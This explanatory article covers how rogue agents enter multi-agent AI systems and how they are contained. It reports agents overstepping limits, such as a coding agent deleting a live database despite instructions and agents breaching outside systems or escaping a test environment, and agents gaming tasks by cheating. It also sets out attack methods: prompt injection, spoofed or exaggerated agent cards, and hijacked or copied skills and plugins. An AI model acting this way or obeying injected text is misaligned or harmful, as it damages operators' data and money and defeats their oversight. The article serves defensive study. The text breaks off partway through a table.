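# Rogue agents in multi-agent AI systems: how they enter, persist, cause damage and can be contained

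## Rogue agents and the systems they enter

A rogue agent is an AI agent that works inside a larger system and acts against the aims of the people who run that system, whatever the cause. Rogue agents are a computer security problem, and that field has long dealt with dishonest insiders and doctored software. The difference here is that the parts of a multi-agent system direct one another in ordinary language, so an outsider who gets text or a component into the system may be able to direct it too.

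### Agents, orchestrators and a travel-booking example

An agent is a language model joined to software that lets it use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. The model itself only takes in text and produces text. The surrounding software runs a loop. It sends the model a task and a list of available tools, reads the reply, runs any tool call the reply contains (such as a web search, a database query or a payment), and adds the result to the model's input for the next turn. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. A tool server is a program that offers tools to an agent, usually over MCP.

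A multi-agent system is a group of agents that pass tasks, messages and data to one another. *Agentic AI* (2025) is a catalogue of threats from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. It describes a multi-agent system as a single-agent system with more agents, communication between them and, optionally, a coordinating agent. This coordinating agent, the orchestrator, splits a task and chooses which other agents do the parts. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026), a survey of the field, instead uses "orchestrator" for the code that runs a single agent's loop.

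Wibowo and Polyzos also separate closed systems, in which one operator controls every agent, from open ones, in which agents from different developers find and call one another. Open systems need shared standards, such as the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), and a way to look up suitable partners. Even a closed system's membership can change while it runs. Some systems create sub-agents on their own to handle parts of a task, according to joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

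For example, an invented travel company has a booking system with an orchestrator, a flight agent, a hotel agent and a payment agent, all of which can read and write a shared notebook. A coding assistant (an agent that reads, writes and runs software on a developer's machine) maintains the programs the other agents run on.

A customer asks for four days in Lisbon for under 900 euros. The orchestrator sends the dates and budget to the flight agent, which searches the airlines' services and writes the best option into the notebook. The hotel agent reads the arrival time from the notebook, searches hotel listings, and adds a hotel, a price and the payment details. The payment agent reads the notebook and pays. No person retypes or checks anything between these steps, and each agent works from text that another agent produced.

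So the payment agent acts on a listing it never saw. A hotel owner wrote the listing, the hotel agent summarized it in a note, and the note looks to the payment agent like another agent's finished work. If the hotel agent has gone wrong, or has merely copied something false, the payment agent can't check the note against the listing.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text, placed in material an agent reads, that the agent follows as an instruction. It works because a model receives the operator's instructions, the customer's request, web pages, tool results and messages from other agents as one sequence of text. OWASP attributes the manipulation of agents' goals to this lack of separation between data and instructions.

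Developers can mark the source of each part of a model's input and train the model to give the operator's part priority. But the marks are just more input, and the model learns the priority from examples, so it may not apply it when the wording is unfamiliar. Language models lack the separation between data and commands that lets a conventional program read a customer's name from a form without ever running it as a command.

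Forbidding the agent to act on anything it reads would not help either. A hotel listing may require guests who arrive after ten to telephone ahead, and an agent booking the hotel should take that into account. The model has to judge which sentences in outside text are relevant to its task and which are attempts to change it, but the attacker is trying to influence the same process the model uses to judge. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend filters and a clear ranking of instructions, but they describe strong input controls as a partial remedy. Wibowo and Polyzos conclude that protection written into the prompt is insufficient and that checks are also needed outside the model.

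In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out private data without the user clicking anything. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed events, classes this as a demonstration because no source documented harm to a customer.

In a system with several agents, one agent's output can carry the injected text to the next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, treats messages between agents as a separate layer of attack, because agents trust what their peers send and a compromised one can pass hostile instructions through the whole network. The attacker also gains the receiving agent's permissions. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a more privileged program to do what they aren't allowed to do themselves.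 For example, a hotel owner who cannot move the travel company's money could get the payment agent to move it.

### Inserted, turned, and misbehaving with no attacker

An inserted agent is one that somebody built or altered to be hostile before getting the system to accept it. In one of OWASP's hypothetical scenarios, a rogue agent poses as the agent that approves payments, so the others let fraudulent transactions through. In the travel company, an outsider might offer the orchestrator a car-hire agent that also collects passport details.

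A turned agent is a legitimate agent that an attacker has redirected after the company admitted it. The company chose it and gave it its permissions, and it keeps its name and credentials. The hotel agent becomes a turned agent if text in a listing leads it to write the wrong payee into the notebook. Identity checks will not expose this, because the agent's name and credentials are still genuine.

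An agent can also misbehave without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible, which turns off security updates because they require restarts. In a real case in July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to leave it alone. Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had breached systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic later acknowledged that its models had escaped a test environment. Both companies put much of the blame on operational mistakes that gave the agents online access and on tasks so hard that the agents cheated.

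Misbehaviour with no attacker makes up a good part of the public record. Of the 487 records that Kumar and colleagues collected, 92 are failures that no adversary triggered, and 87 of these had consequences for a real party. Another 110 records concern attacks or attempts observed in the wild, 92 of which caused real harm. The remaining 285 are vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations, and only 5 of those involved real harm. The catalogue contains only what people chose to disclose, and nobody knows how many agents ran without incident, so these figures are not rates. They still show that most published findings about weaknesses in agents describe what an attacker could do, and that a test made only of attacks will miss the failures that no attacker triggers. An attacker triggers all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a benchmark that Kumar and colleagues examined.

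These cases differ in their cause, though the agent's behaviour may be identical. Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a training lesson from a security vendor, follows an invented agent that indexes a company's documents and reads a planted page written like an internal memo. Nothing on the page resembles a command, but it leads the agent to index a wider range of files and change which ones it treats as important. Security notices gradually drop out of the search results. Every step stays within the agent's permissions. If a colleague had written the same memo in good faith, the agent would have drifted in the same way without any attack. An operator who notices the drift still needs to know whether the page was planted, because that would mean someone has found a way in and may use it again.

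### Rogue agents in official definitions

On December 9, 2025, OWASP (2025) published the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, which more than 100 researchers and practitioners helped write. Each category has a code beginning with ASI, after OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden or injected text that redirects an agent |
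| ASI02 Tool Misuse | Destructive use of a tool the agent legitimately holds |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials or excess permissions that take an agent beyond its scope |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Hostile or altered tools, plugins and agents that a system loads as it runs |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Harmful code that an agent runs |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False or hostile material in what an agent stores and later reads |
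| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged or altered messages between agents |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A fault that grows as automated steps pass it on |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Convincing output that leads people to approve harmful actions |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Misaligned, concealed or self-directed action by an agent |

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, who lead the OWASP list, announced it in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. They describe ASI10 as agents showing "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Their example is the Replit deletion, which involved no attacker. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes ASI10 similarly, as "rogue agent misalignment".

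The ways an attacker gets in have codes other than ASI10: ASI01 for injected text, ASI04 for a hostile component, ASI06 for poisoned notes and ASI07 for forged messages. Two vendors, Snyk and PointGuard AI, in *OWASP ASI10*, read ASI10 as covering what an agent does once it has begun to diverge, not the intrusion that set it off. One attack can therefore need two codes, and filing it under ASI10 alone leaves out how it began. An early public draft of OWASP's supply-chain entry, *ASI04*, warned that a compromised agent that enters through a registry or a coding assistant can persist as a rogue actor and cause damage across the system.

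OWASP does not use the term consistently. *Agentic AI*, which it updated in the same month to match the new list, has an entry for rogue agents in multi-agent systems that covers malicious or compromised agents (inserted and turned ones). Agents that go wrong without malicious input fall under a separate entry on misaligned and deceptive behaviour, although a longer description of that entry later in the document also includes attackers. The document lists the Replit deletion under supply-chain attacks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also use "rogue agents" only for compromised agents and discuss unprompted misbehaviour under another heading. Anyone comparing reports of rogue agents therefore has to check what caused the behaviour in each case.

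US agencies distinguish more firmly between actions an agent takes uninstructed and those an adversary directs. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), a joint paper from the national standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), sets out voluntary practices for handling incidents. It defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by one or more agents that compromise the operator's limits on the task or the means of human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action. In a footnote, the agencies count actions resulting from prompt injection or deliberately backdoored models as instructed, and so do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident.

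The Replit deletion could meet this definition, but an inserted car-hire agent that steals passport details would not, nor would a hotel agent that follows instructions in a hostile listing. Those attacks may still be cybersecurity incidents, which the agencies define by the system or information under threat. The exclusion suits a paper about keeping control of very capable agents during training and testing. It also means that a count of control incidents would leave out such attacks, however common they were.

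### Three ways into the travel-booking system

An outsider can introduce their own component or change into the travel company's system at three places. They can also inject text through material the system ordinarily reads, such as a hotel listing or a customer's email, without the company having to accept a new component or change.

One way for a rogue agent to enter is through the agent registry, a directory that lists agents so that others can find and call them. When a customer wants a hire car and the company has no agent for that, the orchestrator searches the registry and chooses an agent based on the descriptions, called agent cards. If an outsider has listed an agent there, it becomes a candidate for the job. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn of "squatting", in which attackers publish agents or tools under legitimate or similar names.

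The marketplaces where the company's developers get additions for its own agents are also open to outsiders. The hotel agent might get a currency converter from a public tool server, or a skill for handling group bookings. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that gives an agent a new ability. Here the outsider supplies a part for an agent the company already trusts, and a hostile part can make that agent act against the company.

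The remaining way in is the coding assistant, which customers never see. It reads outside code and documentation and can run commands on a developer's machine. It also writes the software for the orchestrator and the other agents, so an outsider who redirects it may be able to alter all of them without interacting with them directly.

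## Entry through agent registries and agent cards

When the travel company's orchestrator looks for a car-hire agent, it can judge the candidates only by their agent cards, which the agents' own providers write. The A2A standard sets the format of these cards. Google published A2A in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026, and more than 150 organizations support it, according to Ghumare's (2026) developers' guide, *A2A v1.0*. The guide's publisher, the Agentic AI Foundation, took in the A2A project in August 2026.

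### From the customer's request to the chosen agent

An agent card is a short structured file. Version 1.0 of A2A defines 14 fields, and a provider must fill in eight of them. Most fields, such as the agent's address, version and sign-in methods, are for conventional software to read. A few contain ordinary prose: the agent's name, a description, and a list of skills, each with its own description and sample requests.

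Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, divide discovery into five steps. For the hire car they would run as follows:

1. The orchestrator receives the customer's request, together with the addresses of providers that might handle it.
2. It fetches each provider's card.
3. Its software places the cards' prose in the model's input, next to the customer's request and the operator's instructions.
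4. The model compares the cards with the request and chooses an agent.
5. The orchestrator sends that agent the task, including the travel dates and the driver's details, and passes the result back to the customer.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows the addresses in step 1 to come from three sources: a fixed path on the provider's own web domain, a registry or other catalogue, and addresses the operator entered in advance. The protocol does not define how a provider joins a registry, according to *Agent Discovery in A2A*, a June 2025 guide from the A2A Project. A2A also still has no standard registry, so each registry's owner decides who may list an agent and what to check first.

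The provider's text enters the system at step 3 and first affects a decision at step 4. The provider's agent has not yet run, so the operator has no behaviour to monitor, and normally no person looks at the cards. Ghumare points out that skills consist of names, tags and examples with no fixed meaning. Matching a task to an agent therefore requires either a model's judgement or a routing table that the operator has written. A routing table assigns each kind of task to a named agent, so the cards' text doesn't affect the choice. But someone at the travel company then has to pick a car-hire agent in advance, and the company can no longer find new agents on demand.

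### False identities, false claims and hidden abilities

One simple deception is to copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address. Ghumare reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, calls this "shadowing". If an outsider copied a large car-hire firm's card this way, the description would still match the real firm in every detail, but customers' data would go to the outsider.

Attackers can benefit from copying a familiar name because orchestrators respond to it. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave orchestrators four helper agents, one of which had a risky goal. Some tasks included labels showing which helpers supposedly came from the orchestrator's own family of models. When the researchers swapped the labels, the orchestrators obtained the risky helper's response nearly three times as often. Even when another helper contradicted that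 response, the orchestrators acted on it in 72% of cases on average. Of three defences, hiding the labels helped most consistently. The labels were not agent cards, so the figures do not carry over to A2A, but an orchestrator reading an unverified card also relies on an identity that somebody else entered.

A provider can also exaggerate its agent's skills under its own name. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines weaknesses that remain in A2A when every participant obeys the specification and has turned on every optional safeguard. The researchers converted the specification into a formal model of 37 states and 76 transitions, then used language models to search it for attacks. Of the 15 distinct attacks that passed automated checks, they confirmed 11 by hand. One of these is possible because providers write their own skill entries and nothing in the protocol tests them.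 A hostile agent could claim expertise in a sensitive field, receive a confidential task, copy the data and return an invented result without breaking the protocol's rules. The researchers found this attack by analysing the specification and did not try it on a running service.

A card can also contain instructions to the orchestrator, so it can be used for prompt injection. In *Agent In the Middle*, a tester at the security vendor LevelBlue set up four dummy agents on one machine. The rogue agent's card advertised general ability and included an instruction to prefer that agent. When the tester asked for the dollar value of one pound, the model identified the currency agent as the most appropriate in its written reasoning, but chose the rogue agent. The tester reported only this one question, and the result does not separate the effect of the advertised ability from that of the instruction.

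In the last kind of deception, the card omits something the agent can do. This is the reverse of an exaggerated card, in which the provider lists something the agent can't do. The car-hire agent's card would have such an omission if it listed only quotes and bookings, because the agent also collects passport details. Reading the card more carefully would not reveal the omission, since every statement in it could be true.

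Undeclared abilities are a concern when the operator would have refused them. An omission is not in itself a sign of an attack, since few providers list everything their agent can do. Undeclared abilities are hard to discover because A2A is designed to hide an agent's tools and reasoning from the agents that call it. The benchmark A2ASecBench includes an attack of this general kind, called capability cloaking.

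### How wording affects the choice

A card can exaggerate without containing an obvious lie. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues, 2026), published in October, measures how much a card's wording affects selection when the agent behind it stays the same. The researchers adapted the selection step of a sample A2A system so that a model, either GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro, read a request and a list of cards and picked one. The requests were 106 flight-booking tasks. The researchers placed a duplicate of the system's air-ticketing agent, with an altered card, alongside the original.

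In the first trial, the duplicate's name was three times longer but had the same meaning, and the models chose the shorter name 96.7% of the time. In the second, one card repeated the same description three times. This added no information, yet the models chose the longer card in 89.6% of cases and gave the remaining tasks to the orchestrator's own entry. The third trial compared a positive description with a negative one of similar length, and the models chose the positive one about 98% of the time. When the two descriptions were closer in tone, the models still chose the more positive one 84% of the time on average.

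The cards described essentially the same service, so the results show that wording can sway a model's choice between nearly equal agents, but not whether it can make a model pass over a better-suited one. The 98% figure is also less informative than the 84% figure, because few providers would describe their own agent negatively. The 84% figure is closer to what an attacker could expect. Qiao and colleagues do not report varying the order of the cards, which can itself influence a model's choice, and both models are well behind current ones.

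Near-ties are likely in practice, though. A registry may list a dozen car-hire agents with similar abilities, and each provider can reword its card as often as it likes. Qiao and colleagues suggest a standard card format, which would leave less room for persuasive wording, or an independent registry that vets its entries.

### What a signature proves

A provider can sign its card so that others can detect changes. The provider's software puts the card into a standard form, so that spacing and the order of fields don't affect the signature. It then computes the signature with a private key that only the provider should hold. The orchestrator checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has changed the address or the description since the provider signed.

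The A2A specification makes signatures optional. It recommends, but does not require, that an orchestrator verify at least one signature before trusting a card. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers have to turn on signing and verification separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. A provider may therefore sign every card it publishes while the orchestrators that fetch them never verify the signatures.

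A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key published this exact text, but the orchestrator still has to know whose key it is. The signature may come with a web address for the public key. An impostor who has copied a card and changed the agent's address can then sign the altered card with a new key and supply that key's address. An orchestrator that accepts any key offered this way will find the signature valid. Lotfi and colleagues include a gap in the trust model for signing keys among the 11 weaknesses they list. An operator can close much of this gap by keeping a list of trusted providers' keys, which the specification permits. Ghumare likewise advises developers to verify the signature first and then decide separately whether they would give work to the organization behind the key.

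Suppose the travel company does all this and knows for certain which car-hire firm published a card. If the firm wrote that it has the lowest prices in Lisbon, the signature proves that the firm made the claim, but no calculation on the text can show whether the claim is true. The signature would also be valid if an intruder had taken over the firm's systems, including its signing key.

Lotfi and colleagues propose that independent bodies attest to agents' skills. The attesting body would sign a statement linking a skill to the agent's identity, its key and a period of validity, and orchestrators would require this statement before handing over a sensitive task. In the researchers' machine-checked model, a false skill claim got past A2A's existing protections, and adding attestation stopped it. However, attestation does not cover how the agent behaves once it has the task, so an agent with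 hidden abilities could still receive an attestation.

### The 310 cards found on the public web

A signature doesn't prove that a card is truthful, so operators also need a way to examine its text. In a study from November 2026, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues began by collecting real cards to see what they look like. They probed 36.1 million domains from an index of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found 310 valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains.

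Two annotators independently read all 310 cards and labelled each as benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300. The other ten disagreements were all between benign and suspicious, and they settled these by discussion. The final count was 282 benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious.

The malicious card advertises an agent for cryptocurrency analysis. Its marketing text includes a claim, placed in the middle, that this agent should be the top recommendation for such tools. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues treat this as an attempt to manipulate an orchestrator's ranking. They did not test whether it had ever worked, and the annotators judged the cards' text without running any of the agents.

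### SECCARD's checks and nine judges

The same researchers built SECCARD, a program that examines a card before the orchestrator acts on it. Its first layer checks that the file is a valid A2A card with the eight required fields. This filters out error pages and unrelated files, but a hostile provider can easily produce a valid card.

The second layer has two parts. The first uses fixed rules to detect commands, unsupported superlatives, mentions of sensitive actions such as transferring funds, odd web addresses, disguised characters and unusually long text. It also compares the vocabulary of the agent's description with that of its skills to find skills that seem out of place. Each sign adds to a score that determines whether the card is rated benign, suspicious or malicious. No language model reads the card at this stage, so prompt injection can't affect the result. But the rules can't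 account for meaning, and they rated the cryptocurrency card only as suspicious.

The other part is a language model judge that reads the card's prose and gives one of the same three verdicts. The judge runs separately from the orchestrator and has no tools or memory, so a card that fools it can cause a wrong verdict but cannot make it do anything else. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues leave operators to decide how to combine the judge's verdict with the rules.

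These checks are designed around ten types of manipulation. The types include instructions, exaggerated claims, skills that are harmless separately but dangerous together, and irrelevant text that buries a hostile passage. Some cards may also contain text meant to influence the checking software.

The researchers tried nine models as the judge, using the same prompt for each. Among the real cards, they counted both suspicious and malicious ones as untrusted, 28 in total. They also made 600 hostile cards by altering 60 benign ones, and had a model write another 260 from scratch. In the table, precision is the share of flagged cards that were untrusted.

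| Judge | Untrusted real cards caught (28) | Benign real cards flagged (282) | Precision on real cards | Altered cards caught (600) | Synthetic cards caught (260) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 64.1% | 97.0% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 28.4% | 25.9% | 92.3% | 86.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 17.8% | 88.0% | 81.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 27.0% | 91.0% | 81.5% |
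| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 33.3% | 86.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 92.0% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 96.4% | 44.0% | 17.9% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 46.5% | 17.6% | 56.8% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 39.1% | 33.7% | 25.8% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Phi-4 caught every untrusted real card but also flagged nearly half of the benign ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite flagged only two benign cards and missed five of the 28 untrusted ones. GPT-5.5 came closest to the human labels overall.

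Mistral Nemo had the oddest results, catching 27 of the 28 untrusted real cards but only about a quarter of the synthetic ones. Stricter scoring explains part of the gap, because in the two artificial sets a judge got credit for a malicious card only if it called the card malicious rather than suspicious. But Nemo also missed 60% of the altered cards labeled suspicious, for which either verdict counted. An operator who switches to a cheaper judge therefore has to test it on more than one kind of card.

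The high scores on the artificial cards also call for some caution, because the researchers made those cards from the same list of ten manipulations that shaped SECCARD. They leave attackers who adapt their cards over time to future work. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged one of the 60 unaltered originals, a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. Its 5.0% rate on the 282 benign real cards is based on a larger sample.

### Precision when bad cards are rare

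A judge's precision depends on how common bad cards are, as well as on the judge. If a fraction *p* of cards is bad, and the judge catches a fraction *r* of the bad cards (its recall) and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the good ones, then:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

In the study, 28 of 310 cards were untrusted, so *p* was about 9%. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of them, along with 14 of the 282 benign cards, so its precision was about 64% (25 of 39).

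If the same judge screened a registry of 100,000 cards in which one card in 1,000 was bad, it would catch about 89 of the 100 bad cards, given its 89.3% recall. It would also flag 5% of the 99,900 good cards, or 4,995. Only 89 of the roughly 5,084 flagged cards would be bad, so precision would fall to about 1.8%, or about one bad card in every 57 flagged. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has a lower false-alarm rate and would reach about 10% precision, but that false-alarm rate is based on only two mistakes.

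The lower figures may be more realistic for an operator who worries only about outright attacks. The study's 9% share comes almost entirely from the 27 suspicious cards. Only one real card was malicious, so malicious cards made up at most one of the 39 that GPT-5.5 flagged (2.6%).

False alarms matter more to a registry owner than to a company choosing an agent. If the travel company is comparing five car-hire agents, a 5% false-alarm rate means it occasionally passes over an honest firm and hires another. A registry owner who rejected every flagged card would turn away thousands of honest providers and still admit about 11 of the 100 bad cards. A large registry would do better to use flags to choose which cards a person should look at.

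### One malicious card and the ease of laboratory attacks

The laboratory attacks needed little skill, since a boast, an instruction or a repeated paragraph was enough to change which agent an orchestrator chose. Yet a search of 36.1 million domains found only one malicious card, and there is no evidence that its agent was ever chosen for a task. The search is good evidence that blatant manipulation was rare among public cards in 2026, but much weaker evidence about impersonation and hidden abilities. A well-made copy of a trusted card looks benign, and so does an honest description of an agent that misuses what it receives.

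The search probably also missed cards that exist only on subdomains, because it probed registered domains. The specification's own sample agent has its address on a subdomain. The search could not reach private registries either. For example, Google Cloud's *Call an agent using its registry A2A endpoint* lists a permission that users need before they can look up agents in the company's registry. Finally, 310 cards are too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample from a larger population, finding one malicious card would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.8%.

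Attackers may also have had little reason to try. With so few public cards, probably not many orchestrators choose among strangers' agents, and a hostile card has no effect until one of them reads it. In the experiments, LevelBlue's tester and Qiao and colleagues each put the rogue card on the orchestrator's list themselves, whereas a real attacker has to find a way to get it there. An orchestrator will never fetch a card from an unknown domain if it uses only addresses its operator has entered or a registry that vets its providers. If the travel company instead lets its orchestrator search a registry that anyone can join, an attacker can put a card on the list as easily as the testers did.

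## Entry through marketplaces for skills, plugins and tool servers

The travel company could install a skill that lets its own hotel agent handle group bookings, instead of hiring an outside agent. An outside agent runs on its provider's computers and receives only what the orchestrator sends it. A skill's instructions go into the hotel agent's input, and any scripts in the skill run wherever the hotel agent runs. A hostile skill can therefore use everything the hotel agent can use, including the shared notebook and the passwords for hotel services.

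The same applies to plugins, which are larger packages that can combine skills, scripts and connections to tools. Some tool servers run on the user's own machine with the user's permissions, and others run on the provider's. Even a remote server supplies tool descriptions that become part of the input to the agent's model.

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 listings from two marketplaces to measure how much access skills can use. Half of the listings contained evidence that the skill could run system commands, and about 13% of the skills could reach passwords or other credentials. Most of these skills are harmless, and none gives the agent new permissions. But a hostile skill can use the permissions the agent already has without bypassing any barrier.

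### From publication to use

A skill is a folder of files. The one required file starts with a name and a short description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products now accept it, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

Li and colleagues report that the major community marketplaces let anyone publish a skill without a prior security review or an account tied to a verified identity. Some marketplaces do scan skills. ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, uses the malware-scanning service VirusTotal and a scanner based on a language model. According to *SkillProbe* (2026), this scanning happens after publication.

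Next, a user or an agent searches for a skill. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes experiments in which agents searched ClawHub and installed the top result, or skipped the search and installed a skill whose name they had generated. The agents never asked the user to choose from a list. ClawHub scored results by their similarity to the search text, which doesn't show who wrote a skill or what it does.

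Installing a skill copies its folder to a place where the agent looks for skills. The user approves this once, and the approval covers all later sessions. The skill's author can list the tools it uses, but in at least one major agent this list only removes the confirmation prompts for those tools and does not block any others. Pandey and colleagues could read the headers of 6,061 listings. Of these, 770 had such a list, and 457 of those lists left out something the skill could do.

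The agent then loads the skill in three stages. At startup it reads only the names and descriptions of its installed skills. If a request seems to match a description, it reads that skill's full instructions. It opens further documents and runs scripts only when the instructions call for them. The model judges relevance from the description that the skill's author wrote, and the agent does not compare the files with the version the user approved. When a script runs, the model receives its output but not its code.

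How much a skill can access when it runs depends on the product. Li and colleagues note that the same skill runs in an isolated environment on Anthropic's API but with the user's full privileges in Claude Code, the company's coding assistant. Claude Code now offers isolation as an option.

An earlier kind of add-on had stricter controls. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI launched in 2023, ran on their providers' servers, could perform only the operations they declared, and had to pass automated and human review. They were also harder to write, and few developers or users adopted them. OpenAI shut them down in April 2024.

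### The copied Paperclip skills

An attacker can take advantage of a popular skill by publishing a copy under a similar name. *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, published in August 2026 by the security vendor Zenity Labs, documents such an attack on real users.

On July 2, the attacker created a GitHub organization with a name resembling that of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied Paperclip's entire source code there, including its skills. Three days later, the copied skills were on skills.sh, a marketplace run by the web company Vercel. Anyone who inspected them then would have found exact copies of the harmless originals. On July 11, when the copies already had thousands of installs, the attacker added a hostile setup guide in seven places. That day, the copies ranked eighth on the marketplace's trending list.

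The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. They sent the agent to the guide only if it needed to install or start Paperclip, and the guide led it to download and run a program that collected login keys and cloud credentials. Loading a skill in stages saves space in the model's input, but here it also kept the hostile text out of the file a reviewer was most likely to read.

The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main public index of Python software. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills stayed available for three weeks after they became malicious, but Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

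By then skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole family. Zenity says it doesn't know how many victims there were, and the install total doesn't measure this. The total adds up the counters of many related skills, so one user could account for several installs. Some installs also came before July 11, while the skills were still clean. An agent with an altered skill was compromised only if it followed the hostile instructions. Zenity's tests captured the credential-stealing program and showed that the attack worked, but didn't measure how often it succeeded.

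The figure is better evidence that a copied listing can become popular, although Li and colleagues assume that attackers can inflate such counters. Attackers can also exploit the popularity of an existing collection by submitting a skill to it. In an experiment covered in The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, the security firm AIR submitted a fake skill to a collection with around 36,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. AIR also promoted the skill with an Instagram ad, and says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. The skill collected only the user's email address. The Hacker News (2026) advises scepticism about the 26,000 figure, which comes only from AIR, because the firm was launching its own marketplace.

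### Changes after approval

The Paperclip copies turned hostile only after users had started installing them. Invariant Labs, a security company, had demonstrated a similar weakness in tool servers in April 2025. Its test server at first offered a harmless tool that supplied random facts. After the user approved the tool, the server added hostile instructions to the tool's description. An agent also connected to the user's WhatsApp account then sent the user's messages to the attacker. The laboratory demonstration showed that a server could alter an agent's behaviour without the user installing anything new.

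Skills have the same weakness because, as Li and colleagues explain, the user approves a skill's identity and not a particular version of its content. Honest authors also revise their skills, so treating every change as an attack would not work. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) reconstructed the histories of 3,159 skills and found a median of two recorded revisions between the first and last versions. About 60% of the revised skills had grown longer. Users may also have trouble finding out what changed, since ClawHub was the only marketplace in *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) that provided version information.

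What a skill does can also change while its own files stay the same. It may send the agent to a web page that someone later edits, or install outside software that someone later replaces. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, 2,871 listings declared dependencies on outside software, and 99% of these did not specify an exact version for at least one dependency. For 75 listings, the software came from a host that an outsider might be able to take over.

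Attackers can also take over a genuine skill. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, from September 2026, cites the firm's earlier research on 925 skills in use that could be hijacked through the repositories that hold their files and change history. AIR puts the number of affected agents at 134,000. This is the firm's own figure, and it does not mean that criminals compromised that many agents.

### Plugin4Shell and the unverified version lock

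Pinning is meant to protect users from changes made to a plugin after it has been reviewed. A marketplace reviews one version of the plugin and records its commit hash, a 40-character identifier for an exact snapshot of the code. The agent should then install only that snapshot, even if the plugin's author later turns hostile, because changed code gets a different hash.

On September 17, 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw it called Plugin4Shell in four widely used coding assistants. The assistants requested the pinned, reviewed snapshot of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make that request return different code without the victim clicking anything, and the assistant would still report that it had installed the reviewed version.

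An attacker needed control of a plugin's repository to exploit the flaw, but pinning is supposed to protect against hostile authors and hijacked repositories. AIR's claim of millions of vulnerable agents refers to agents exposed to the flaw, not agents known to have been attacked. The firm also sells a marketplace that it says the flaw did not affect.

To fix the problem, the assistant must compare the code it receives with the pin and stop if they differ. Marketplaces can't fully solve the problem because the assistant fetches the code. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported on September 21 that Anthropic had fixed Claude Code and OpenAI had fixed Codex, but Microsoft had not released a fix for GitHub Copilot, and Google did not plan to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

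### Estimates of how many skills are malicious

Published estimates range from less than 0.1% to about 12% of skills. Two come from the security vendors Koi, which audited ClawHub in February 2026, and ESET, whose findings Expert Insights reported in July in *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026). The others come from research papers: the study by Pandey and colleagues, an earlier one by Liu and colleagues that they summarize, and *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026).

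| Study | Sample | Method | What counted as malicious | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 ClawHub skills, later over 10,700 | Vendor audit | Koi's own verdict | 341 (11.9%), later 824 (about 7.7%) |
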